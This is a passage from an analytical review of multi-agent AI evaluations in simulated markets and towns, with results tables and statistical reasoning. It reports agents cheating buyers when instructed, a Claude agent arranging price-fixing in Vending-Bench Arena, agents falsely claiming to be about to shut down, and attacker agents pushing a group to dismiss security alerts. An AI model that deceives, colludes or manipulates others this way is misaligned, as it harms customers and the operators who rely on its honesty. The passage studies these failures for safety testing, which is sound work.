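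A tester therefore needs to score the same deal twice, once by the agent's own ranking of the books, to show how well it trades, and once by its owner's ranking, to show whether the trade was worth making. An agent with a high first score and a low second one needs a longer interview, and a better negotiating model would help it very little.

The researchers then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is stronger evidence than Project Deal's four markets, since the outcome of a single run may depend on which two agents happen to talk first. But every rerun used the same people and books, so the reruns, like extra games against the same partner, give a more precise result for that group without showing how much results would differ for another. All the agents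 in both experiments were also Claude models, so neither experiment shows how an agent would fare among agents from other developers.

### A hundred traders in BazaarBench

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, did mix developers. Their market, published in October, resembles the second-hand trade on eBay or Facebook Marketplace, where strangers list goods, negotiate and rate each other. It combines a simulated economy with a held-out co-player test in three steps:

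1. A hundred agents that all run on one base model trade for 30 simulated days.
2. The researchers save the state of the market, including everyone's goods, messages, ratings and unfinished deals.
3. In a copy of that market, the tested model takes over 20 of the agents for seven more days while the other 80 keep the base model.

The third step resembles Melting Pot's visitor mode, except that the visitors inherit the histories and promises of the agents they replace. Each test in a given base market starts from the same moment with the same 20 positions, so every tested model faces the same situation.

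The goods come from a public sample of 20,367 eBay items. Each agent has an invented persona, a stock of goods, something it wants to buy, and price limits. Each time step covers two simulated hours, and some agents are more likely than others to act in a given step. Agents can choose from 31 actions, such as searching, making offers, sending simulated photos and leaving ratings.

Accepting an offer does not reserve the item. A seller can therefore promise one phone to two people, and has to keep track of its own commitments. This is one of six kinds of failure that Wang and colleagues looked for:

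- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller doesn't own
- promising one item to several buyers
- trying to confirm a deal too early, before an inspection or the scheduled delivery
- sharing private information, or moving a conversation or payment off the platform
- making a claim about reputation that the platform's records don't support

For each failure, they recorded whether the agent considered it in its written reasoning, attempted it, reached another participant with it, got a response, and carried it through. Ownership records and other data settle many of these questions automatically. GPT-5 judges those that depend on the meaning of a message, so those counts depend on its judgment.

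Each of the three base markets used a different model. Agents were instructed to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and protect private information. By day 30, they had still carried through 306 failures in the GPT-5.5 market, most commonly double promises; 490 in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro market, most commonly early confirmations; and 229 in the GPT-5.4-mini market, most commonly privacy failures.

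Almost all double promises that reached another participant went all the way through, including 141 of 143 with GPT-5.5. Some unsupported claims about reputation also reached other agents in all three markets, but none got a response.

### Deadlines and orders to cheat

Wang and colleagues tested five models in each base market under three sets of instructions, in 45 runs total. The first set was the ordinary one, and the second added deadlines, such as completing three sales within five days. The third told the 20 tested agents to get money out of others by means such as listing goods they didn't own.

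With deadlines, the tested agents committed to 1,921 deals, up from 1,457, and every model attempted more double promises, raising the total from 71 to 107. Agents that make more deals have more opportunities to promise something twice. At the same rate per deal as without deadlines, there would have been about 94 attempts. The remaining increase suggests that agents also became somewhat more careless per deal.

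Agents in a hurry were also more likely to buy from a seller that had broken the rules. The share of their completed purchases linked to a false listing or a double promise rose from 14% to 19%. It rose by about ten percentage points in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini markets but did not rise in the GPT-5.5 market. The harm a deadline does to buyers therefore seems to depend on the sellers.

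With instructions to cheat, the models differed much more. These are the shares of tested sellers' deals that the platform recorded as complete although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised:

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
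| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest share under ordinary instructions and by far the highest when told to cheat. Its attempts to overstate an item's condition rose from 2 to 677, an increase that testing only with ordinary instructions would not have revealed.

Two models barely changed when instructed to cheat, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 made fewer attempts to overstate the condition of goods or sell goods it didn't own than it had under ordinary instructions. GPT-5.4-mini tried to list unowned goods 22 times under both sets of instructions. When told to cheat, it considered doing this in its reasoning only five times, so most of these listings were probably mistakes, though they would still harm any buyer who paid.

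The tested agents appeared to profit from cheating. Their average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from goods that the sellers had never held. The platform's completion rate fell only slightly, from 86% to 83%, so an operator watching that number alone would have thought the market was healthy.

However, the profit from cheating depends heavily on how the simulation handles inspections. Of the 370 bad sales that the platform recorded as complete under instructions to cheat, 356 had gone through after the buyer inspected the item. An inspection returns a quality value stored with the listing, and it can succeed even when the seller has nothing to show. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results assuming that an inspection always reveals the problem and the buyer refuses to pay. Average earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions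 to cheat, which reduced the gain from cheating from about $13 a week to about 50 cents.

Real buyers fall between these two assumptions, since they miss some defects but would notice that there is no phone. Gode and Sunder's result applies to dishonest traders as well as random ones, since the same agents made a large profit or almost none depending on one market rule. But the recalculation assumes that agents wouldn't change their methods. If inspections always worked, a cheating seller could insist on shipping, where the platform allows no inspection.

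### Price agreements between vending machines

Checking for BazaarBench's six failures would not reveal a price-fixing agreement, because sellers who agree not to undercut each other can still own everything they list, describe it accurately and deliver it on time.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to coordinate their prices in Vending-Bench Arena. In this benchmark, several agents run competing vending machines and can write to each other, and each tries to make as much money as possible. The original Vending-Bench could not have revealed this behavior because it has only one agent.

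Suppose 100 customers each value a drink at $3 and every machine charges $2. The customers gain $1 each, or $100 in total. If the sellers all agree to charge $2.50 and everybody still buys, the customers gain only $50 and the sellers take in another $50. Each seller's score goes up and the combined gain of buyers and sellers stays the same, so a tester who reports only those measures would miss the harm to customers. Reporting the customers' gain separately, as Bansal and colleagues do, would reveal it.

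The Andon Labs case shows that a language agent can propose a price agreement and that others may accept it, but not how often this happens. A tester could estimate that by running many such markets, half with messages between sellers and half without, and comparing the prices. The markets without messages are necessary because high prices alone don't prove an agreement. Copies of one model might choose the same high price because they reason alike.

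### What one market costs

The main weakness of much of this evidence is the small number of markets. BazaarBench had 300 agents across only three base markets, each with different goods and a different model. If one market has more failures than another, the cause may be the model, the goods or chance. Wang and colleagues resampled the tested agents to calculate 95% intervals for the changes between sets of instructions. These intervals reflect how results might vary with a different choice of agents within the three markets, but not how they might vary in a new market with a different history.

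A hundred agents in one market don't count as a hundred independent observations, because they trade with each other. One early fraud can make many of them cautious, and one generous seller can lower prices for everyone. If the outcomes of any two agents in the same market have a correlation of ρ, then an average over N agents is only as precise as one over

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 9. Doubling the size of the market raises it only to 9.6, while running a second market of 100 doubles it to about 18. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually run more markets instead of larger ones, as long as each is large enough to behave like a market.

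Each additional market is expensive, however. With 100 agents, 12 steps a day and 30 days, a BazaarBench base market has at most

100 × 12 × 30 = 36,000 agent turns

Suppose each turn uses 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language model companies bill for, and a million tokens cost $2. The market would then use 360 million tokens and cost $720 to produce one independent observation. The real cost would be lower because agents don't act in every step, or higher if they need several model calls per turn or use a more expensive model.

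The Hoeffding bound that gave sample sizes for partners also applies to market outcomes measured on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of deals that are honest. Estimating such an outcome with a margin of 0.05 takes 738 markets, or about $531,000. If the tester knows that results vary little between markets, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 markets are enough, which would cost $11,520. With three markets and no such knowledge, the margin is 0.78, so the true average could be almost anywhere on the scale.

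Saved markets make comparisons between agents much cheaper. A seven-day continuation has at most 8,400 turns and costs up to $168 under the same assumptions. The three base markets and 45 continuations in BazaarBench would therefore cost at most $9,720. If each of the 45 tests had started with its own 30-day market, the maximum would have been $39,960. Wang and colleagues recorded 357,608 calls to the agents' models, which would cost about $7,150 at 10,000 tokens each.

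The saving comes from reusing the same three histories. This suits a tester comparing which of five models cheats most in a given market, since all five start from the same position. It is much less useful to a regulator estimating how often such markets go wrong, because all 45 continuations come from only three independent histories.

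## Simulated towns and societies of agents, 2024–2026

In the simulated markets of 2025 and 2026, the tester sets the rules and the agents trade under them. Simulated societies give agents a wider range of tasks, which may include preserving a shared resource, passing their own laws or keeping themselves alive. The tester measures whether the society keeps functioning.

### GovSim and the shared resource

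*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a resource that grows back if they leave enough of it. Each month they decide how much to take, and they can talk to each other. All five run on the same language model.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles by the next, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15 in the first month, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to 50, which they take in the second month. Each agent then has 25 tonnes, compared with 20 if they had all taken 10 a month. After four months, each still has 25 tonnes, compared with 40.

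Only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success.

One explanation is that the agents didn't foresee what their harvests would add up to. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a hint meant to fix this. Before each harvest, agents read in the prompt that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount (10 tonnes in the lake example). This changes what the test measures, because an agent that cooperates after reading the hint may still be unable to work out the safe amount alone.

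The 54% figure describes models available in 2024, so it isn't evidence that current models would fail. Later work has also changed the simulated society. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in a GovSim commons and cites other research on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation. If a newer model does better in a commons with elected leaders, the improvement may come from the leaders rather than the model. A fair comparison would run the new model under the 2024 rules. It would still be a self-play test, since GovSim fills the society with copies of one model.

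### Five worlds with the same rules

In May 2026, *Emergence World*, by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI, compared whole societies built on different models. It put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and it receives real New York weather and news. Agents have over 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. They store memories, write diaries and keep notes on their relationships.

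An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants. Agents can also propose laws, which pass with 70% support and can have irreversible effects, such as deleting an agent.

Four worlds each used a single model. In the fifth, Claude and GPT-5-mini each ran two agents, and Grok and Gemini each ran three. The characters, rules and starting resources were the same in all five worlds.

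| World | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | 12 |

The Grok agents began punching and robbing each other within hours, and all were dead within about a week. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but also died. They must have run out of energy, since they never cast a vote and so none can have been voted out. Their world would have ranked among the safest on a test that counted only crimes.

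The Claude world had no punches, thefts or arson, but it had the most verified deceptions. In almost all of them, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the records showed that it still had some. The count is hard to compare across worlds because a claim repeated to five agents counts five times, and agents that all survive have more time to lie than agents that die early.

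The researchers found these deceptions by having Gemini 2.5 Flash flag suspicious actions and then checking the flags against the town's records. In the mixed world, the records confirmed only 12 of 28 flags. Some of the others were truthful reports of theft that the model had misclassified as lies.

The crime counts partly depend on how each model interprets its role. The prompt calls violence criminal but also lists punching as a way to restore an agent's "Influence". The character Anchor, a conflict mediator, has instructions to use physical confrontations. The arson tool's description restricts it to cases where the "character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that plays a villain because of this wording might behave quite differently with access to a real building's controls.

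### The same model among other companies' models

The mixed world tests whether a model's behavior depends on which other models are present. These are crimes as a percentage of all actions:

| Model | Among its own copies | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues call this kind of change normative drift, meaning that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of those around it. They ran each world several times, but don't say how many, and report one representative run of each. Each world's general character was consistent across runs, but the numbers varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better and describe their observations as illustrations, not causal findings.

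The increase for Claude comes from three actions out of 8,168, all by one agent, Kade. On the tenth day, after a Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These three actions form a single episode. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed world and 1,826 in the Claude world, so even if it had been equally likely to start such an episode with each action in either world, there was a 69% chance that a single episode would occur in the mixed world.

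Based on the logs, Kade may have stolen in retaliation for the burning of its home, which didn't happen in the Claude world. Retaliation doesn't require drift, since an agent playing tit for tat defects among defectors and cooperates among cooperators without changing its policy. A tester could distinguish retaliation from drift by moving Kade to a peaceful town. Kade should stop stealing if it had only been retaliating, but it might continue if it had adopted its neighbors' norms.

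The fall in Grok's crime rate is much larger, but the characters changed along with the mix of models. Grok played all ten characters in its own world and only three in the mixed one. Characters played by the same model can differ greatly. In the mixed world, Gemini's crime rate was 7.8% as Flora and 0.6% as Anchor. Comparing the same three Grok characters in both worlds, over many runs, would show how much of the fall was due to the presence of other models.

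The study therefore gives a believable example of a model acting differently among other companies' models, but it does not reliably estimate the size of the effect. Akkil and colleagues use the study to argue for certifying models in representative mixtures, which is reasonable even if the effect turns out to be rare.

### Following the money in a town economy

So much happens at once in Emergence World that the cause of any one outcome is hard to find. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) made causes easier to find in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* by recording every transaction. Their simulated town reproduces Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 agents. Agents work shifts for wages and buy things, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. Money enters the town only through tourists and leaves only through a government account.

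In one experiment, tourists arrived 12 times as often in some runs as in others. Each run lasted two simulated weeks, with nine runs planned at each level. The amounts are in Nepalese rupees:

| Outcome | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
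| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Revenue rose by about 1,048,000 rupees, almost exactly as much as tourist spending did. Without tourist spending, revenue was about 202,000 rupees with few tourists and 203,000 with many, so residents spent about the same in both cases.

Total revenue rose 4.62-fold because the number of active businesses, meaning those with customers, grew by a factor of 1.50 and their average revenue by a factor of 3.07. The businesses kept nearly all of the extra revenue. Wages rose by only about 7,000 rupees, less than 1% of it, and this small rise could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

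This reasoning depends on complete records. Regmi and colleagues checked every agent's balance against its own transactions in all 91 of their runs and found no discrepancies. However, their strictest checks don't cover the businesses' accounts, and the wealth held there is puzzling. It was 9.8 million rupees with few tourists and 14.9 million with many, a difference almost five times as large as the extra revenue.

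The accounts also can't show why owners didn't share the money. Owners could change prices, but agents used that tool only about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 tool calls. The software didn't link busy weeks to higher pay. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but didn't test this. If the reminder worked, it would mean the agents had overlooked the option rather than had a settled preference for keeping the money.

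About 97% of the agents' invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on how many conversations an agent could be in, but agents kept sending them. In the GovSim experiments, communication was essential to cooperation, so a town where agents can rarely talk is a poor place to learn whether workers would negotiate better pay.

### Windfalls and longer runs

To test what happens when money reaches residents directly, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of the 100 agents, chosen at random. The other 80, who lived in the same town, served as a comparison. Nearly 13 days later, the recipients still had 96.7% of the money. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees since the gift, while the others had spent 1,896. The extra 200 rupees is 4% of the gift and could be due to chance. For people, Regmi and colleagues cite extra spending of 20% to 50% of a gift.

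This suggests that the agents are unusually reluctant to spend, but 13 days is a short time to spend a windfall. The town may also offer little worth buying. An agent that has eaten enough has no obvious use for more food, and the simulation doesn't seem to give it a reason to save for a large purchase such as a motorcycle.

The length of a run can change the conclusion about how much agents move up or down in wealth. After two weeks, the ranking of agents from richest to poorest had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.964 between the first and last rankings. The correlation was 0.832 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.752 in the only run of 26 weeks.

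The same objection applies to the tourist experiment. Few real employers would raise wages within two weeks of the start of a busy season. None of the longer runs included the rise in tourism, so the 26-week run doesn't show that wages stay flat for half a year. Expense probably limited the longer runs, since the 91 runs together used 21.5 billion tokens.

Replacing the model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared. For example, the median agent's wealth fell by 23%. But gpt-oss-20b also failed more often at using the economic tools, so the drop may partly reflect rejected orders rather than worse decisions. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, but that comparison used only six pairs of runs and could have missed a moderate effect.

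### Agents that copy each other

Both towns are too complicated for anyone to calculate in advance what their agents will do. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used a much simpler society and tried to predict how it would respond to an attack. Twelve agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, repeatedly judge the same security alert, either escalating it to a person or dismissing it as harmless.

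In each round, the software draws 12 random pairs. Paired agents choose without seeing each other's current choice. According to the instructions, matching earns 100 points and differing loses 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including what its partner chose. After 15 rounds, the researchers replace some agents with attackers that always dismiss.

Tests of a single agent poorly predicted how a group would behave. Magistrali and Shani used two nearly identical alerts about a data backup. In the first, a minor log entry was missing, and in the second, the entry had arrived late and matched. An agent judging alone dismissed the first alert with a probability of 39% and the second with 34%. In groups without attackers, the order reversed, with about 26% for the first and 54% for the second.

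A clear rule protected the group much better. When the instructions said that nobody may dismiss an alert with a missing audit record, honest agents dismissed such alerts only about 1% of the time, even when six of the 12 agents were attackers. The rate rose to about 5% when the attackers also gave persuasive reasons. The danger was greatest in borderline cases, where the agents had little other information to rely on.

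### Forecasting the effect of an attack

To make the forecast, the researchers first measured how agents respond to each other before any attack. They did this by finding g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its five remembered partners dismissed it, for each d from 0 to 5.

Suppose N agents include k attackers, and the honest agents dismiss with probability m. The chance that an honest agent's partner dismisses is then

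φ = [k + (N − k − 1)m] / (N − 1)

The number of dismissals in its memory should roughly follow a binomial distribution, so its own probability of dismissing is

F(m) = Σ C(5, d) φᵈ (1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d)

where the sum runs over d from 0 to 5. The forecast is the value of m at which F(m) = m. There, honest agents dismiss just often enough to keep each other dismissing at that rate.

For the alert with the missing entry, g rises from 21% when no remembered partner dismissed to 66% when all five did. With six attackers, the equation balances when honest agents dismiss about 48% of the time. Dismissals then make up (6 + 5 × 0.48)/11, or 76%, of the choices they see, and agents who see that many dismiss about 48% of the time.

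The main test used the other alert, with numbers of attackers that the researchers had held out:

| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The errors are all under one percentage point, well within the five-point limit the researchers had set. That limit was generous, since guessing 65% every time would also have passed. A better sign is that the forecast beat estimates interpolated from actual attacks with one, three and six attackers, although it used only data from before any attack. Magistrali and Shani had seen the results of those attacks when they chose the type of model, so the test wasn't completely blind.

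In ten further tests with up to 48 agents, the forecasts were always too high, but by no more than five points. A straight line fitted to the same pre-attack data had an average error of 1.0 points in these tests, compared with 2.3 points for the forecasts.

The method did worse with the alert with the missing entry. With six attackers, the dismissal rate reached about 60% by the end of a 30-round attack, compared with a forecast of 48%. This is probably because agents rarely dismissed this alert when there were no attackers, so the data contained only 11 decisions by agents that had seen five dismissals in a row, a situation that is common during an attack.

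### Predicting when a group tips

Magistrali and Shani call a group captured when at least 75% of its honest agents dismiss in three consecutive rounds. They used simulations to predict how often and how soon this would happen. An average dismissal rate doesn't show when a group will be captured.

These predictions were less reliable. With 12 agents, six of them attackers, the median capture came at round 12, within the predicted range of 6 to 18. With 48 agents and 16 attackers, it came at round 6, before the predicted range of 11 to 58. With four attackers among 12 agents, three of eight groups tipped within 20 rounds, although the researchers had predicted at least four.

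Groups can also tip without an attack. In two sets of eight runs without attackers, one group tipped in the first set and three in the second. An operator who treated every tip as a sign of sabotage would raise false alarms.

Capture wasn't permanent. Replacing the attackers with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds brought the dismissal rate back to about 53%, close to its original level. When six attackers were removed without being replaced, all four groups recovered but tipped again about 50 rounds later, possibly because chance swings are larger in a group of six.

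### When sharing reasons helps

A first test, with three attackers that gave persuasive arguments, examined whether agents resist an attack better when they can read each other's reasons. When honest agents' reasons were hidden, the attack raised the dismissal rate from 26% to 47%. Making the reasons visible seemed to help, since the rate barely changed under attack (from 43% to 41%), but it had already raised dismissals before the attack began.

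A second test separated these effects. The researchers copied each group after 15 rounds and continued one copy with six attackers and the other with none. They also tried replacing the honest agents' reasons with random words of the same length:

| What agents see | No attack | Attack | Increase in points | Groups captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 | 6 of 6 |
| Real reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 | 6 of 6 |
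| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 | 1 of 6 |

Real reasons made the attack much less effective, but every group that shared them still tipped, because those groups were already close to the threshold. Whether sharing reasons counts as a defense therefore depends on whether the operator wants to limit the attackers' influence or the number of dismissed alerts. The random-word control shows that text can change the group's decisions even when it contains no argument.

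The results come from one small model and one kind of task, and the instructions rewarded conformity. The researchers also tried models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, but these almost always gave the same answer to a given alert, which left too little variation to fit a forecast. Their consistency doesn't show that they would resist pressure on a task that was harder for them.

### Growing a failure from known rules

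This kind of experiment closely fits the program for safety research that Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agentic Microphysics*. They argue that researchers can't learn what produces group failures by listing the possible ones or by watching a large simulation in which many things vary at once. To explain a failure, researchers should be able to produce it from local rules they have written down, such as who sees whose messages, who acts first and how much each agent remembers.

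The idea comes from earlier social science. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that mild preferences about neighbors can produce strongly segregated neighborhoods, even if nobody wants that result. Pierucci and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents in five steps:

1. Choose a failure to explain, such as price fixing or a false rumor that spreads.
2. State which local rules might be enough to cause it.
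3. Build a small society with those rules and see whether the failure appears, then vary the rules one at a time.
4. Use the same society to test ways of preventing the failure.
5. Compare the results with data from deployed agents.

Their own example, from an unpublished manuscript by the same group, concerns herding, where agents converge on the same choices. Language agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and decided which to endorse. The researchers shuffled the items for every visit and varied whether agents could see earlier endorsements. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few items. A visible endorsement made an item near the top more likely to be chosen, but additional endorsements made no consistent difference. Even strong endorsement didn't help items further down.

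The experiment suggests that agents crowd around popular items because of the order of the feed, rather than the popularity counts that an observer might blame. If so, hiding the counts would do little to stop an attacker who can control the order, but shuffling the feed separately for each agent would spread their attention over more items.

Making a failure happen this way shows that certain rules are enough to cause it, but other rules might cause it too. Pierucci and colleagues therefore also require evidence about the process itself and a comparison with real deployments.

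Schelling wrote the rule his residents followed, whereas researchers can specify what a language agent sees and still not know how it will respond. Magistrali and Shani measured the response, but a measured response curve applies only to one model and one task. In the Pokhara town, changing the model changed every outcome even though the rules stayed the same, so a failure produced with one model has to be produced again with the next.

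## Whether a simulated economy predicts a real one

A company or regulator can rely on a simulated market only if the real market would behave similarly after deployment. Using the same models and rules in the simulation helps, but the real market may have a different mix of agents, and approving a new agent can change that mix.

### Certifying an agent inside a population

Akkil and colleagues, who built Emergence World, say that current safety certification tests models in isolation and uses the results to license deployment. They would instead test a model in representative mixtures of agents, with the model set up as it will run in practice. They interpret the thefts by a Claude agent in their mixed town as a sign that a model that is safe alone may behave unsafely among other companies' models.

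Even a fixed policy like tit for tat does well in some populations and badly in others, so the case for such tests doesn't depend on that interpretation.

But it is hard to say which mixture is representative. In the mixed town, two of the ten agents, both Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. With different agents in those two places, the town might have been nearly peaceful. Akkil and colleagues also used cheaper versions of each company's models to save money on the 15-day runs, and the flagship versions might behave differently.

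The developer shouldn't choose the mixture of co-players alone, because it benefits from easy ones. A marketplace operator knows which agents trade there and how often, but it earns money from those agents. I would have operators supply the records and an independent tester draw the co-players from them. The co-players stay held out if the tester draws them only after the developer has submitted its agent. The tester could add rare, dangerous co-players and report those results separately. Competing developers would still have to make their agents available, which they may not want to do.

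Someone also has to require the test. Developers already commit themselves to some evaluations. For example, the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests for dangerous capabilities that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires (Anthropic, 2026). A company policy or a law could require population tests in the same way. To be enforceable, it would have to state who chooses the mixture and when the result expires.

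### When a certificate should expire

Suppose a shopping agent overpays in 1% of its deals with ordinary sellers and 10% of its deals with pushy ones, and its certificate allows 3% overall. If a share q of its deals are with pushy sellers, it overpays in (1 + 9q)% of all deals, so it meets the limit as long as q is at most 2/9, or about 22%. The certificate could state this share and expire when the market exceeds it. Annual renewal would be too slow if a new version of a popular model made many sellers pushy overnight.

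Somebody would have to monitor the market for this to work. Akkil and colleagues suggest using early warning signs, because crime counts in their five worlds diverged within the first week. Five worlds are too few to show that such signs are reliable.

The certificate also has to define which agents count as part of the population. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of multi-agent security, that agents may join during a run or create other agents. Suppose a certificate holds as long as at most 20% of agents are malicious. If 20 of 100 agents are malicious and each launches one copy of itself, attackers make up 40 of 120 agents, or a third.

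A failure in a mixed population may not be caused by the mixture. To check, Yang and colleagues recommend rerunning the test without the relevant connection between agents. If an agent reveals its customer's address whether or not other agents can message it, the agent already had the fault. If it reveals the address less often without messages, the interaction made the problem worse. If it never reveals the address without them, the interaction is necessary for the failure. This comparison doesn't work for collusion, which can't exist without a connection between agents. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 works on evaluation and identified isolating the effects of interaction as an open problem.

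Some protections depend less on the mixture of co-players. Akkil and colleagues recommend rules that the software enforces, such as blocking a tool unless the agent has a signed authorization. An agent without the authorization can't use the tool, however persuasive its co-players are. Such rules reduce what a population test has to cover, but they can't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as sellers all charging a high price.

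### How deployment changes the population

A test can be accurate when the tester runs it and become wrong because people act on the result. Suppose two agents bargain over $10. Two ordinary agents get $5 each. A hard bargainer gets $8 from an ordinary agent and leaves it $2. Two hard bargainers reach a deal only one time in five, so they average $1 each. If a share s of agents bargain hard and agents meet at random, the average earnings are:

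- hard bargainer: 8(1 − s) + s = 8 − 7s
- ordinary agent: 5(1 − s) + 2s = 5 − 3s

The first hard bargainer earns about $8 in a market where everyone else earns about $5, so a test would correctly show that it does well. Other owners then have a reason to switch to hard bargaining until both kinds of agent earn the same, which happens when three quarters of the agents bargain hard (s = 3/4). At that point everyone averages $2.75, a little more than half of the original $5.

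A tester can partly predict this by running the market with different shares of the new agent. In this example, average earnings are 5 − 4s² dollars, where s is the share of agents that bargain hard, so they fall from about $5.00 at 1% to $4.00 at 50% and $1.76 at 90%. Melting Pot's visitor and resident modes allow a similar comparison.

It is harder to foresee how other developers will respond. They might program their agents to refuse any offer below $4, and no test population can include an agent that nobody has written yet. Certifiers therefore need to keep measuring outcomes after deployment.

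### Two guardrails in a hotel market

Even with the right mixture of agents, a simulation may not contain the behavior it is meant to test. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, September 2026) describes this problem in its own simulated market for hotel stays. The market was meant to test whether two guardrails (rules that a platform imposes on its agents) would improve deals between buyers and sellers.

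Each buyer had hidden values for features such as breakfast, a quiet room or late checkout. It also had a spending limit, requirements it couldn't give up, and an outside option, which is what it would gain by booking elsewhere. The seller could ask questions in two rounds before making an offer. The same Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5, 3 or 14 billion parameters, played both sides.

One guardrail blocked questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and outside option. The other required sellers to offer inessential features as optional extras instead of forcing buyers to take them.

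If V is the buyer's value for the stay, p the price, C the seller's cost and o the value of the outside option, then

- buyer's gain = V − p − o
- seller's profit = p − C
- welfare = V − C − o

Welfare is the sum of the first two lines. As in Magentic Marketplace, the price cancels out of this sum, so a guardrail that only lowers the price moves money from sellers to buyers. To raise welfare, a guardrail has to produce more deals or better combinations of features.

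In Zhu and Chang's first results, average welfare was higher with the two guardrails together than without them at all three model sizes, by as much as 87.4 units. But the two groups also made deals in different ways. Sellers without guardrails had to offer one complete package, which the buyer could only accept or reject. Sellers with guardrails offered a basic room with optional extras, and software picked the best combination for the buyer.

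Suppose a package includes a sea view that costs the seller $30 and is worth $10 to the buyer. A buyer who can decline the view saves $20 of welfare, even if the platform has no rule about what sellers may offer. Zhu and Chang therefore repeated the experiment with the same offer format and the same selection software for everyone. These are the changes in average welfare from adding both guardrails, for the same 30 buyers:

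| Model size | First experiment | Same format for everyone | 95% interval for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

Most of the gain for the smallest model had come from the format, and for the middle one the guardrails now seemed harmful. The largest model still showed a gain, and about three quarters of it came from more buyers completing a deal (90% instead of 77%). But each guardrail on its own slightly lowered welfare with this model, and the two noticeably reinforced each other only at this size, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

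### Repeating the conversations

Zhu and Chang ran only one conversation per buyer under each set of rules. To check whether the results were stable, they took the four buyers with the largest gains in the 14-billion-parameter market and ran three new conversations for each under both sets of rules. Their average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. In the new conversations, the guardrails lowered welfare for one buyer and made no difference for another.

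Some decline was likely because the researchers had picked the four largest gains, which were probably due partly to luck. Differences between conversations with the same buyer and rules accounted for about half of the variation in this test, even though the models ran on a low-randomness setting. With only four buyers, the test had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 181 units or more.

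### Sellers that didn't pursue profit

The guardrails were a response to sellers that exploit what they know about a buyer, so testing the guardrails requires sellers that try to make a profit. Zhu and Chang gave the largest model three sets of instructions. Sellers told to be compliant averaged 25.8 in profit, and those told to be self-interested averaged 57.5. Sellers pushed harder to make a profit averaged only 33.8, although they asked about five times as many questions to find out how much they could charge.

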